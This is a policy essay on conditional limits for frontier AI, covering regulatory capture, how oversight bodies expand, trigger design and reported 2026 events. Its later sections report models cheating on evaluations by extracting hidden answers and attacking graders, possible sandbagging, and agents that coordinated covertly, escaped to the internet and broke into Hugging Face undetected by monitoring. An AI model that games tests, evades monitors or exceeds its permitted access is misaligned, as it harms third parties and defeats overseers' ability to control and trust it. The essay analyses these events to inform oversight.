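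A company can also capture regulation by making the regulator dependent on it. Under the October draft, developers could pay the evaluators who inspect them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Cimino said Anthropic was still working on how to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, fear that under Amodei's November plan companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as quoted in Common Dreams. They argue that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers case by case, so even an honest regulator might approve dangerous development.

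### Evidence that would separate the motives

Statements are easy to make, so the useful evidence is how a company acts when a rule would harm its interests. The three motives lead to different predictions about what it will do.

| What to watch | Postponement | Capture | Sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strict bill close to what the company has asked for | Opposes it or asks for more study | Supports it if rivals bear most of the cost | Supports it at a cost to itself |
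| Preemption of state laws | Wants it before federal rules exist | Wants it in return for rules it helped write | Accepts it only for stricter federal rules |
| Thresholds for blocking a model | So high that they rarely apply | Where it already complies and rivals do not | Low enough to stop its own models |
| Evaluators | Invited, and easy to dismiss | Chosen and paid by the company | Chosen by the government or another independent body |

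In 2024, Google, Meta and OpenAI behaved much as we would expect if their aim was postponement. Meta also put $65 million, which thezvi describes as anti-regulation money, into the 2026 midterm elections and later withdrew $25 million of it. Anthropic's record is mixed. Its support for the state disclosure laws fits sincerity, but those laws added few obligations for a company that already published its safety policy. The thresholds in its October draft suggest postponement, and the arrangements for paying evaluators suggest capture. But the draft would also let a court halt a model's use inside the company, a real constraint on Anthropic that, according to thezvi, would have had no chance earlier.

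As a direct test, Bullock proposes writing the strong federal bill that Amodei's November essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it. Because Amodei has already endorsed the content, the company could not easily object that somebody else had misunderstood the technology, as it could with SB 1047. Amodei has promised to make passing such a law one of his top priorities. His support would mean most if the bill had a real chance of passing, since endorsing a hopeless bill is no harder than making a promise.

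## The objection that preparatory bodies grow into controllers

Opponents of international control expect preparation to lead to control, whereas critics of postponement expect governments to prepare and then do nothing. Before governments can cap training runs, they need a register of chips, inspection methods and an institute with the staff to judge the results. Once these exist, opponents of control argue, imposing a cap takes little more than an order, and officials whose budgets depend on the danger will keep finding reasons to impose one. A trigger for binding limits would then offer weak protection, because the same officials would decide whether it had been met.

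### Who fears the machinery

On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance" on AI, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he argued that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". Earlier in the meeting, Bengio asked governments to develop verification technology so that countries that distrust each other could still make agreements. China wanted the UN to play the central role in governing AI. Russia's delegate did not see how such a general subject fitted the Council's mandate.

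Kratsios (2026) repeated the rejection five months later in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He said that "risk-focused obsessions" become "excuses for bureaucratic management and centralization".

The United States has an interest in this argument, since it leads in AI and would probably give up the most under a shared limit. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that Trump's order on AI exports aims to secure American dominance by spreading American technology, standards and governance models abroad. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but Kratsios never explained to the Council how a body that only gathers information would come to control anything.

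Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, had already offered part of an explanation in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested that the world might need enough surveillance to intercept anyone attempting a hugely destructive act. Thierer argues that such a system might well fail to prevent the catastrophe and would still allow "highly repressive state controls" on communication and movement.

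He also argues that the monitoring would not stay narrow, because good and bad uses of robotics rest on largely the same science. Officials would have to watch all the research and judge every possible use, and scientists who feared for their trade secrets would abandon some valuable work. In a post for the Technology Liberation Front (2023), Thierer called authoritarian control over computation and science a "very real existential risk", but considered the risk from AGI hypothetical.

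Thierer's case against a worldwide system with live access to all research does not automatically count against a list of large data centres, which is much more limited. He supports constant communication between governments, which suggests that he could accept an incident channel. But he treats tracking computing power as a step of the same kind as the worldwide system, and the objection depends on whether tracking leads to such a system.

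The critics of 2026 are more worried about what a regulator would do to the industry. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the investor David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, dismissed Amodei's proposed agency as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China adopted no such constraint. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* warns that established companies would capture a power to block models and use it against competitors. In his June essay, Amodei conceded that regulators often lack the information they need to make the right decisions.

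### Why organisations outgrow their mandates

Political scientists have two well-known explanations for mandate expansion, the growth of an organisation's powers beyond those it was founded with. Ernst Haas developed the first in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the body through which six countries had begun to run their coal and steel markets together. He called the process spillover. States that share one task find they cannot do it well without sharing the next. For example, a common coal market works badly if each government sets railway rates to favour its own mines. Companies and officials who benefit from the first step then press for the second.

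A chip register could grow in the same way. It shows where chips are but not what they are used for, so officials might ask for records of use. A developer can divide a training run among several sites, so they might ask for network records too. As algorithms improve, smaller clusters become powerful enough to matter, and the register would have to include them. Each extension would serve the register's original purpose. The MIRI draft applies the same reasoning to research, which it would restrict because Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to undermine any cap on compute.

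Haas later accepted that spillover is not automatic. In the 1960s, French president Charles de Gaulle delayed European integration for years because he did not want to give up more national authority.

In *Rules for the World* (2004), Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore put more weight on the staff. They argue that international officials have authority partly because they appear expert and impartial. Governments give these officials vague mandates, and the officials decide what the mandates mean in practice, tending to define problems to fit what they already know how to do. For example, economists at the International Monetary Fund began by helping countries through temporary shortages of foreign currency. They came to see domestic policy as the cause of the shortages, and attached policy conditions to their loans.

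In this account, a preparatory body can expand without anyone seeking power. Testers at an AI institute who find no danger in a finished model may honestly conclude that they should have seen its training data, an earlier version, or how the company uses it internally. If Haas is right, governments will usually see the gap and agree to fill it. Barnett and Finnemore give more reason to worry, because staff can extend their work through how they interpret their mandate, without a vote.

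### Nuclear safeguards, 1957 to 1997

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Its safeguards are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. The agency's founding statute allowed it to apply them mainly to projects that it supported or that states submitted to it. The first rules, from 1961, covered only small reactors. By 1968 the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, had extended them to large reactors and to plants that reprocess or manufacture fuel. A country could still have one reactor under safeguards and another outside them.

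The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, changed this by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that the NPT's drafters could give the job to an agency that had existed for more than a decade. Supporters of preparation can cite this as a success, though opponents can also cite it as proof that preparatory bodies grow into controllers.

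Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their companies or expose their secrets, so the standard agreement that followed limited routine inspections to agreed points in each plant. The IAEA had formal authority to check that a state had declared all its material, but in practice inspectors mostly checked what had been declared.

Iraq showed how little regular inspections could reveal. It was a member of the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council found a large secret uranium enrichment programme, part of which was at Tuwaitha.

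In 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right under existing agreements to demand special inspections of undeclared sites. The agency tried to use this right in North Korea the next year, after laboratory analysis suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

The IAEA's staff then drew up stronger measures in two groups. They argued that the first group needed no new authority. It included swabbing surfaces for traces of nuclear material in places inspectors could already enter. The Board let the staff go ahead with these measures in 1995. The second group required a new legal instrument, the Additional Protocol. The Board approved its model text in May 1997, after negotiations open to all members. A state that accepts the protocol must also report on uranium mines, some research that uses no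 nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually on 24 hours' notice.

| Step | What drove it | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Wider rules, 1961 to 1968 | More kinds of nuclear plant | The Board, then each state that accepted safeguards |
| Safeguards on all peaceful material, from 1970 | Fear that more states would build weapons | Each state, by joining the NPT and signing an agreement |
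| Special inspections at undeclared sites, 1992 | Iraq's secret programme | The Board, under existing agreements |
| Swabs in places already open to inspectors, 1995 | Iraq and North Korea | The Board, following the staff's reading of existing agreements |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | The limits of existing agreements | The Board, then each state separately |

Over forty years the agency went from checking a few small reactors to searching for hidden programmes, so people who expect inspection bodies to grow have a good case here. The main cause was a failure that alarmed governments, which fits Haas better than an explanation based on ambitious officials. But the staff also contributed by designing the new measures and deciding which ones needed no new consent. Later they went further and began planning inspections around everything they knew about a country. From 2012, Russia and others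 objected that this changed states' obligations without asking them, and the staff had to assure members that it created no new rights or duties.

Each state could choose whether to accept the largest steps. More than 140 have brought the Additional Protocol into force, while Brazil and Egypt have long declined to sign it. Iran applied it voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021. States sometimes faced pressure to accept the protocol. Australia, for example, made it a condition for selling uranium to states without nuclear weapons.

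The IAEA also never gained the power to stop a weapons programme. It reports violations to the Security Council, where governments decide what to do. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, by contrast, a finding by the institutes would itself oblige a government to order a pause, so the testers' judgement would carry more weight from the start.

Nuclear material also has few uses, which limited how far the inspectors' work could spread. Thierer quotes a Brookings scholar, John Villasenor, who pointed out that computing power has an essentially limitless number of legitimate uses. An AI agency that expanded as the IAEA did could therefore end up overseeing far more of ordinary economic life.

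### What the AI bodies may do so far

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the obvious test of the American objection. Minkara recounts that the General Assembly created it by a resolution of 26 August 2025, after an advisory body to the Secretary-General recommended it. Its 40 members serve until February 2029. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, it will publish an annual report that synthesises and analyses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It cannot demand a company's data, inspect a data centre or set a limit.

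The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States requested a vote on the panel's members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel and the accompanying Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert. Newsday reports that American allies voted in favour.

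A duty to summarise research hardly seems like overreach, so the objection makes more sense as a prediction that governments will use the summaries to demand rules. There is already some pressure to widen the panel's work. China's delegate urged it to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue", though this may mean only that the panel should write about it. Britain's delegate asked the members to agree on and publish their procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements, which would make it easier to notice if the panel strayed from its role.

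National institutes have gained little power. No law gives the British or American institute a general power to block a model, and both still depend heavily on developers' cooperation. The network of institutes has no authority over developers either. In the United States, the government's powers initially shrank. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required developers to report their largest training runs and share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

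The EU's AI Office, which opened in 2024, gained its enforcement powers through legislation rather than by reinterpreting its job. Under the AI Act as adopted that year, the European Commission, acting through the office, can from August 2026 demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine their developers. The European Parliament and member governments wrote both the powers and their start date into the law.

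Washington then showed that a government can control frontier models without a dedicated regulator. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 was based on export controls. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and made the company delay the full release and divide it into restricted tiers. Fortune (2026) describes these interventions as having "few rules or transparency". A government that refuses to build a regulator may therefore still regulate, with fewer rules about when and how. But the episode also supports the opponents' fear, because officials needed only a judgement about a model's capabilities to impose restrictions under existing powers.

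None of this rules out later growth. Most of these bodies are less than three years old, and the IAEA had existed for 34 years when inspectors uncovered Iraq's nuclear weapons programme.

### How much the risk should count

The worked example from the case for preparing can include this risk. Suppose that if the danger is not real, the preparatory bodies still impose the limit with probability g, causing its full loss of 10. The danger is real with probability 0.2, so this adds 0.8 × 10g = 8g to the expected loss from preparing. With the earlier 0.85 chance at each step, the total is 9.95 + 8g. Even if unnecessary control is certain (g = 1), the total is 17.95, which is below the 20 for doing nothing.

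Someone who puts the danger at 0.05 gets a different answer. The expected loss is then 5 from doing nothing and about 3.2 + 9.5g from preparing, so preparing is worse once g exceeds about 0.19. If the loss from unnecessary control would be 50, because it brings the kind of repression that Thierer fears, even a person who puts the danger at 0.2 should prefer doing nothing once g exceeds about 0.25. A moderate chance of mandate expansion is therefore enough reason for sceptics about AI danger to prefer doing nothing.

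### Keeping a body to its purpose

Governments could lower that chance with a sunset clause, which closes a body on a fixed date unless its members vote to keep it. The UN's refugee agency shows how weak this can be. It started in 1951 with a three-year mandate, which the General Assembly kept renewing for half a century before removing the time limit in 2003. The agency lasted for a good reason, since there were always more refugees, but any organisation facing renewal has staff and allies who will argue for it. A sunset clause on an AI limit would also let a developer prepare a large training run and wait for the limit to expire.

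Separating testers from enforcers would reduce the testers' temptation to find danger. An institute would publish its results, and a different body would decide whether to restrict the model. This resembles the division between the IAEA and the Security Council. That division has also let governments argue for years over how to respond to a violation, and a conditional agreement leaves less time for such delays. The two roles may also be barely separate in practice if politicians feel obliged to act on any alarming result.

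A rule that each state must consent to each new power gives governments stronger protection. But it is slow, as shown by the six years between the discovery in Iraq and the model text of the Additional Protocol. It also protects citizens much less than governments, because a government that wants to watch what its own people do with computers will gladly consent to a system that helps it do so. Requiring consent therefore addresses Kratsios's concern about the sovereignty of nations better than Thierer's concern about what states do to individuals.

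Inspectors could also use methods that reveal little, such as measuring a data centre's power use or rerunning a sample of its declared work at a secure site, without copying the owner's models or data. Equipment that can perform only one kind of check is harder for officials to use for other purposes. But the treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It website combines such methods with tight control. It would let the agency slow the connections between chips so that they could run models but not train them, and require owners to switch chips off when verification could not give enough assurance.

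### Growth by design

The website accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who want a ban on superintelligence now. They reject smaller steps that merely keep the option open, because they doubt that the evidence will become much clearer before it is too late. Their draft shows how much discretion an agency might have once it existed.

If Anyone Builds It proposes an International Superintelligence Agency, whose director-general could immediately change the compute thresholds and the boundaries of restricted research if inaction posed a security risk. The changes would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved them. The council would have fifteen members and a quorum of ten, and a majority of those voting could decide if there was no consensus after 24 hours, so six votes could be enough to keep a stricter limit in force for every member state.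 The agency could also monitor the employment and whereabouts of people who had worked on restricted research, which is very close to what Thierer warned about.

The draft does contain restraints. Every party must agree to changes in the main text, inspectors must protect confidential information, and a country faces at most twenty short-notice inspections a year. But a majority of the council can raise that limit. The treaty has no end date, though its members would review it every three years.

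Milder proposals also include a route from preparation to control. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded standards body that would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition of selling a model. Altman prefers an American-led forum that certifies countries and companies and uses access to markets and frontier models as leverage. ThePrint reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that the industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal, which suggests he expects that someone may slow it down.

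The charge of mandate expansion only partly fits these designs, since control is one of their stated purposes. Part of the disagreement is about who may impose it and when. Kratsios would leave the decision to national governments, Scholefield and colleagues would give it to a network of institutes, and the draft from If Anyone Builds It would often leave it to a council majority. Opponents who mainly fear that an agency will quietly expand its powers have some reason to prefer a treaty that spells out the trigger and those powers, because a vague mission leaves staff more to interpret. To win them over, negotiators would have to settle who can change the thresholds, and by what vote, before hiring inspectors.

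## Can danger be recognised in time?

In the worked example, governments have a 0.85 chance of recognising a real danger in time. Nobody can calculate the true figure, but two events in 2026 provide some evidence. OpenAI declared that one of its models had crossed the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks, and a group of its agents broke into another company's systems after weeks of signs that should have caused alarm.

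### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has five parts. The indicator is whatever worries the parties, such as a model's ability to break into computers. The measurement is how they observe it, and the threshold is the level at which the limit should start. A judge decides whether a model has reached that level, and a deadline sets how long the judge may take.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's if-then policy, has most of these parts. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write programs that exploit them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a goal. OpenAI runs automated tests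 first, and experts investigate further if the results warrant it. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee, but the main text sets no deadline.

Two honest experts could disagree about how many systems count as "many", so the verdict depends heavily on who is judging. The framework also requires "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a high score isn't decisive by itself. That is sensible when a test may be faulty, but it makes it easier for a company to explain away an inconvenient result. The people drafting a treaty would face the same choice between a rule that officials apply mechanically and a judgement that somebody can distort.

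### Tripwire capabilities

By late 2024 three companies had published detailed thresholds without explaining how they chose them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria for a good one:

1. There is a plausible way in which a model with the capability, widely deployed without protections, would add to the risks that society already faces.
2. The protections are difficult. If a cheap measure would work, developers should simply adopt it now.
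3. Without protections, there is a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
4. The description is concrete enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
5. The capability might emerge fairly soon.

The third criterion excludes many real harms. For example, AI could help criminals commit fraud on a large scale, but early cases might lead banks to improve detection before losses reached that scale.

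For the fourth, Karnofsky introduces the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. It would be much harder than the substitute tests that most testers used in 2024. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a biological weapon. As a precedent, he mentions that an American weapons laboratory during the Cold War asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

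A model that passes even a limit eval could still lack the dangerous capability, but testers would have no practical way to find out. Karnofsky would have developers assume a strong possibility of danger at that point and act on that assumption. The same rule would help with inconclusive tests under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

He sketches six tripwires, including the biological-weapons adviser from his earlier primer. Two others matter most for the events of 2026.

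The first is AI that dramatically speeds up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws. Defenders could use the same ability to fix their systems, but the number of new attacks might overwhelm them, and a government that had stolen the model could use it in secret. Karnofsky points to NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that relied largely on two exploits and did an estimated $10 billion in damage. If such exploits became far more common, he thinks the damage could reach tens of billions of dollars a year, though he considers this case weaker than some of his others. Developers would first study whether the model helped attackers more than defenders. They might then need safeguards and security that could withstand state-backed groups. In a limit eval, professionals who look for software flaws would work with the model, and testers would measure whether they found and exploited many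 more.

The second is AI that can do all the work of the main research teams at a top AI company for a similar total cost. A dramatic acceleration of progress beyond the pace of 2022 to 2024 would also count, whatever its cause. The leading teams probably had no more than a few hundred researchers each in 2024, and Karnofsky estimates that such a model could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands. New dangers might then appear faster than anyone could prepare for them, and a lead of a few months might shift the balance of power between countries. He calls the worst outcomes, which include extinction, speculative and highly debatable. The protections would be the most demanding on his list: security against the strongest spy agencies, a plan for detecting models that seek power for themselves, and international coordination to prevent a violent race. Testers could give models tasks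 from real research, but some of these take months to complete. They could also watch for faster AI progress, but they would see it only after it had begun.

### Four kinds of trigger

Governments could also tie a limit to training compute, an observed incident or a finding by an expert panel. These triggers fail in different ways.

| Trigger | False alarms | Missed dangers | Openness to manipulation |
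|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Some, because a model can pass a stand-in without having the dangerous skill | Skills that testers fail to bring out or never thought to test | Developers can train on the test, and models can cheat or underperform |
| Training compute | Many, because most large models may be harmless | Smaller models that use better methods, and gains made after training | Developers can split or underreport runs, though large data centres are hard to hide |
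| Observed incident | Few, if investigators can establish the cause | Any danger that has not yet done visible harm | Companies can conceal or play down an incident, and rivals can exaggerate one |
| Expert finding | Depends on how much doubt the panel will accept | Dangers hidden from the panel or outside its expertise | Governments choose the experts, and companies control much of their evidence |

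Compute is the easiest of the four for a foreign inspector to check, but it is the weakest indicator of danger. Incidents are the most persuasive evidence, but they come only after someone has been harmed. It therefore makes sense to combine the four. Compute can determine which models to test, as in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a worrying test result can lead to expert review, and a serious incident can trigger an emergency review of a model that passed.

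Testing flagged models a second time removes many false alarms but misses more of the dangerous models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 1,000 large models are dangerous, and that a test detects 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so nearly three alarms in four will be false, and governments may stop taking them seriously. If testers then give the 67 flagged models a second, independent test of the same accuracy, about 16 dangerous models and two or three harmless ones will be flagged again. Most of the remaining alarms will then be correct, but the testers will miss about four dangerous models instead of two. In practice they would probably miss more, because a model that hid its ability in the first test might well hide it in the second.

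Even an accurate test result can go out of date. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better tools and methods for using the model. A model could therefore cross a threshold months after its release without any further training.

### How well tests worked in 2026

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. A time horizon would be an attractive trigger because it is a single number that rises with general ability. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

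In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and found that it cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it included attacks in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests used to grade it.

The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating. When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours. When it excluded attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If a treaty had required development to stop at 40 hours, whether OpenAI could continue would have depended on the scoring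 rule.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied that Sol was not far beyond existing models and could not fully automate AI research. This expert judgment may well be right, but it rests partly on the company's own evidence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the publication. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

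Models can also notice that they are taking a test. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, which reasoned about its test environment, though this does not prove that Sol behaved differently as a result. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face read the published paper and code for their test and tried to work out how the grader would score them. Many already had the correct answer but kept attacking other systems because they mistakenly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

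A model that recognises it is being tested might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework lets testers either find a method that brings out the model's full ability or assume a cautious upper bound on it. Assuming an upper bound protects against missed dangers but will stop more harmless models. It also requires the parties to agree on how much ability a model might be hiding.

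### Have triggers already been met?

Some people who want a pause argue for retroactive if-then commitments. They want companies to act as if they had promised in 2020 to stop at the signs of danger somebody would have listed then. The list might have included a model that deceives people or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close. They conclude that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the necessary protections and developers have put them in place. They think it matters little whether a model met every condition exactly, because developers should stop when a model looks potentially dangerous.

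This is a useful check on people who have grown used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. But whoever writes the list today already knows what models have done and can choose conditions to fit that behaviour. People in 2020 also knew less about which signs mattered, and learning more can be a good reason to change a threshold. A condition published in advance is therefore better evidence, and OpenAI had published one.

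On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Staff had reached this conclusion the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level. It had released the first model it treated as High only in February.

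The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is fairly close to the limit evals that Karnofsky described. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks on known flaws. A perfect score cannot show how much more a model can do, and Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this version, and during the test it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

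The finding led OpenAI to tighten security, delay parts of the model's development and initially restrict the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI then concluded that its safeguards were good enough to release Astra, and published this conclusion on the same page as its finding that Astra was Critical.

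Neither finding had any consequence under an international agreement. OpenAI had said that relevant government agencies would help test Astra, but no foreign government gained the right to check the results or object to the release.

### What the Hugging Face incident set in motion

The break-in at Hugging Face came before the finding about Astra and involved different models. OpenAI traces it to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on a shared internal system. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who responded when the shared system failed in early July did not know how significant it was. They repaired the system and resumed testing. The agents found new ways to communicate and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, 60 days after the first note. OpenAI's security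 alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

So the evidence existed, but it had not reached anyone who both understood it and could stop the tests. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these evaluations. A government relying on the company for warnings would have learned even less. OpenAI later asked METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excludes most of the period when the warning signs appeared.

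OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training and adding a new internal trigger. When its monitoring system raises an alert of the most serious kind, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether the alert is real. This trigger has all five parts, including a deadline. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring increases the compute needed to run the models it covers by roughly 20 percent.

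OpenAI later replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident. A live case in September is better evidence. When a model reached the internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

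Other companies did not treat the incident as a common trigger, and each company judged its own models by its own rules. In mid-August, as OpenAI was slowing its work, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Governments moved more slowly. By the end of September the United States and China had agreed to set up an incident channel, and 22 leaders had endorsed the Finnish-Norwegian call for control of frontier models, but neither step limits what anyone may build. The break-in may have helped bring about both steps, though the timing alone cannot show this.

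### Did the evidence move policy, or did the threshold move?

Supporters of conditional limits can point out that OpenAI disclosed an unwelcome result within a day and accepted delays because of it. The company also kept some of its new caution. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that each model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI has since held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

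Sceptics can point to OpenAI's own framework. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that at the Critical level it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached it, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the 2025 version, OpenAI had also stopped tracking persuasion, one of Karnofsky's six tripwires, because it decided that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

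For cyberattacks, though, the threshold did not change. The definition of Critical that OpenAI applied to Astra was almost word for word the one it had published sixteen months earlier. OpenAI had more freedom over the safeguards, because it both chose them and judged whether they were sufficient. No outside body had decided beforehand whether refusing 91.5 percent of forbidden requests would be enough. If negotiators copied this design, the trigger would work, but the developer could lift the limit as soon as it was satisfied with its own protections. To prevent this, they would have to specify the required protections as carefully as the threshold and have someone other than the developer judge whether those protections were sufficient.

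### When the decisive evidence may come too late

The risk of losing control of a model is harder to detect in advance than the model's ability to help someone make a weapon. Testers can study the steps of making a biological weapon without making one, but the only conclusive evidence that people can't control a model might be that they have already lost control of it, and by then a limit would be useless. Before that point, a sufficiently capable model might pass its tests by hiding how it would behave outside them.

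This possibility makes good behaviour difficult to interpret. METR found Sol's cheating partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour, which suggests the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. METR says a conventional test before release cannot settle this, since evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

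For example, after the July incident, OpenAI designed tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. Astra may simply be much better behaved, or it may have recognised the tests as traps.

Automated research could also shorten the time available. One of OpenAI's two indicators for Critical self-improvement is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If a judge needs three months to be sure, the company will have made progress in that time that would have taken fifteen months at the 2024 rate. The other indicator, a research agent that outperforms human scientists, could give an earlier warning but is harder to measure.

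The usual reply is that models will fail in smaller ways first. The July incident supports this, since the agents wrote down much of what they were doing, some refused to take part, and the damage was small. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and changed its practices. A model just becoming able to deceive people will probably do it badly, so the reply is persuasive for the models of 2026. But it still depends on somebody acting on the warning, and nobody did in May.

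It is less persuasive about later models, because developers train them to stop the behaviour that gave the warning. Training may remove the cause or only teach the model to hide it, which is why METR welcomes OpenAI's policy of not penalising models for what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI also says that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Governments could therefore make the monitoring condition that OpenAI proposed in November binding, so that development stops when testers can no longer follow what a model is doing, even if they have not seen it do anything dangerous. This rule would sometimes stop a harmless model that was only hard to understand, but it would not depend on catching a dangerous one that had learned to hide.

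## Will promises hold when the trigger is reached?

A government can recognise a danger in time and still decide to carry on. The worked example gives the promise to stop a 0.85 chance of holding, the same as for each of the other two steps. That may be too high, because the government has to keep the promise just when it has the most to lose by stopping.

### Why promises weaken as they fall due

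In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a problem called time inconsistency. The plan that is best to announce today may not be the best to carry out later, even if nothing unexpected happens and the planner's aims stay the same. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams to protect houses there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the better choice. People foresee this and build, and the government pays for the dams.

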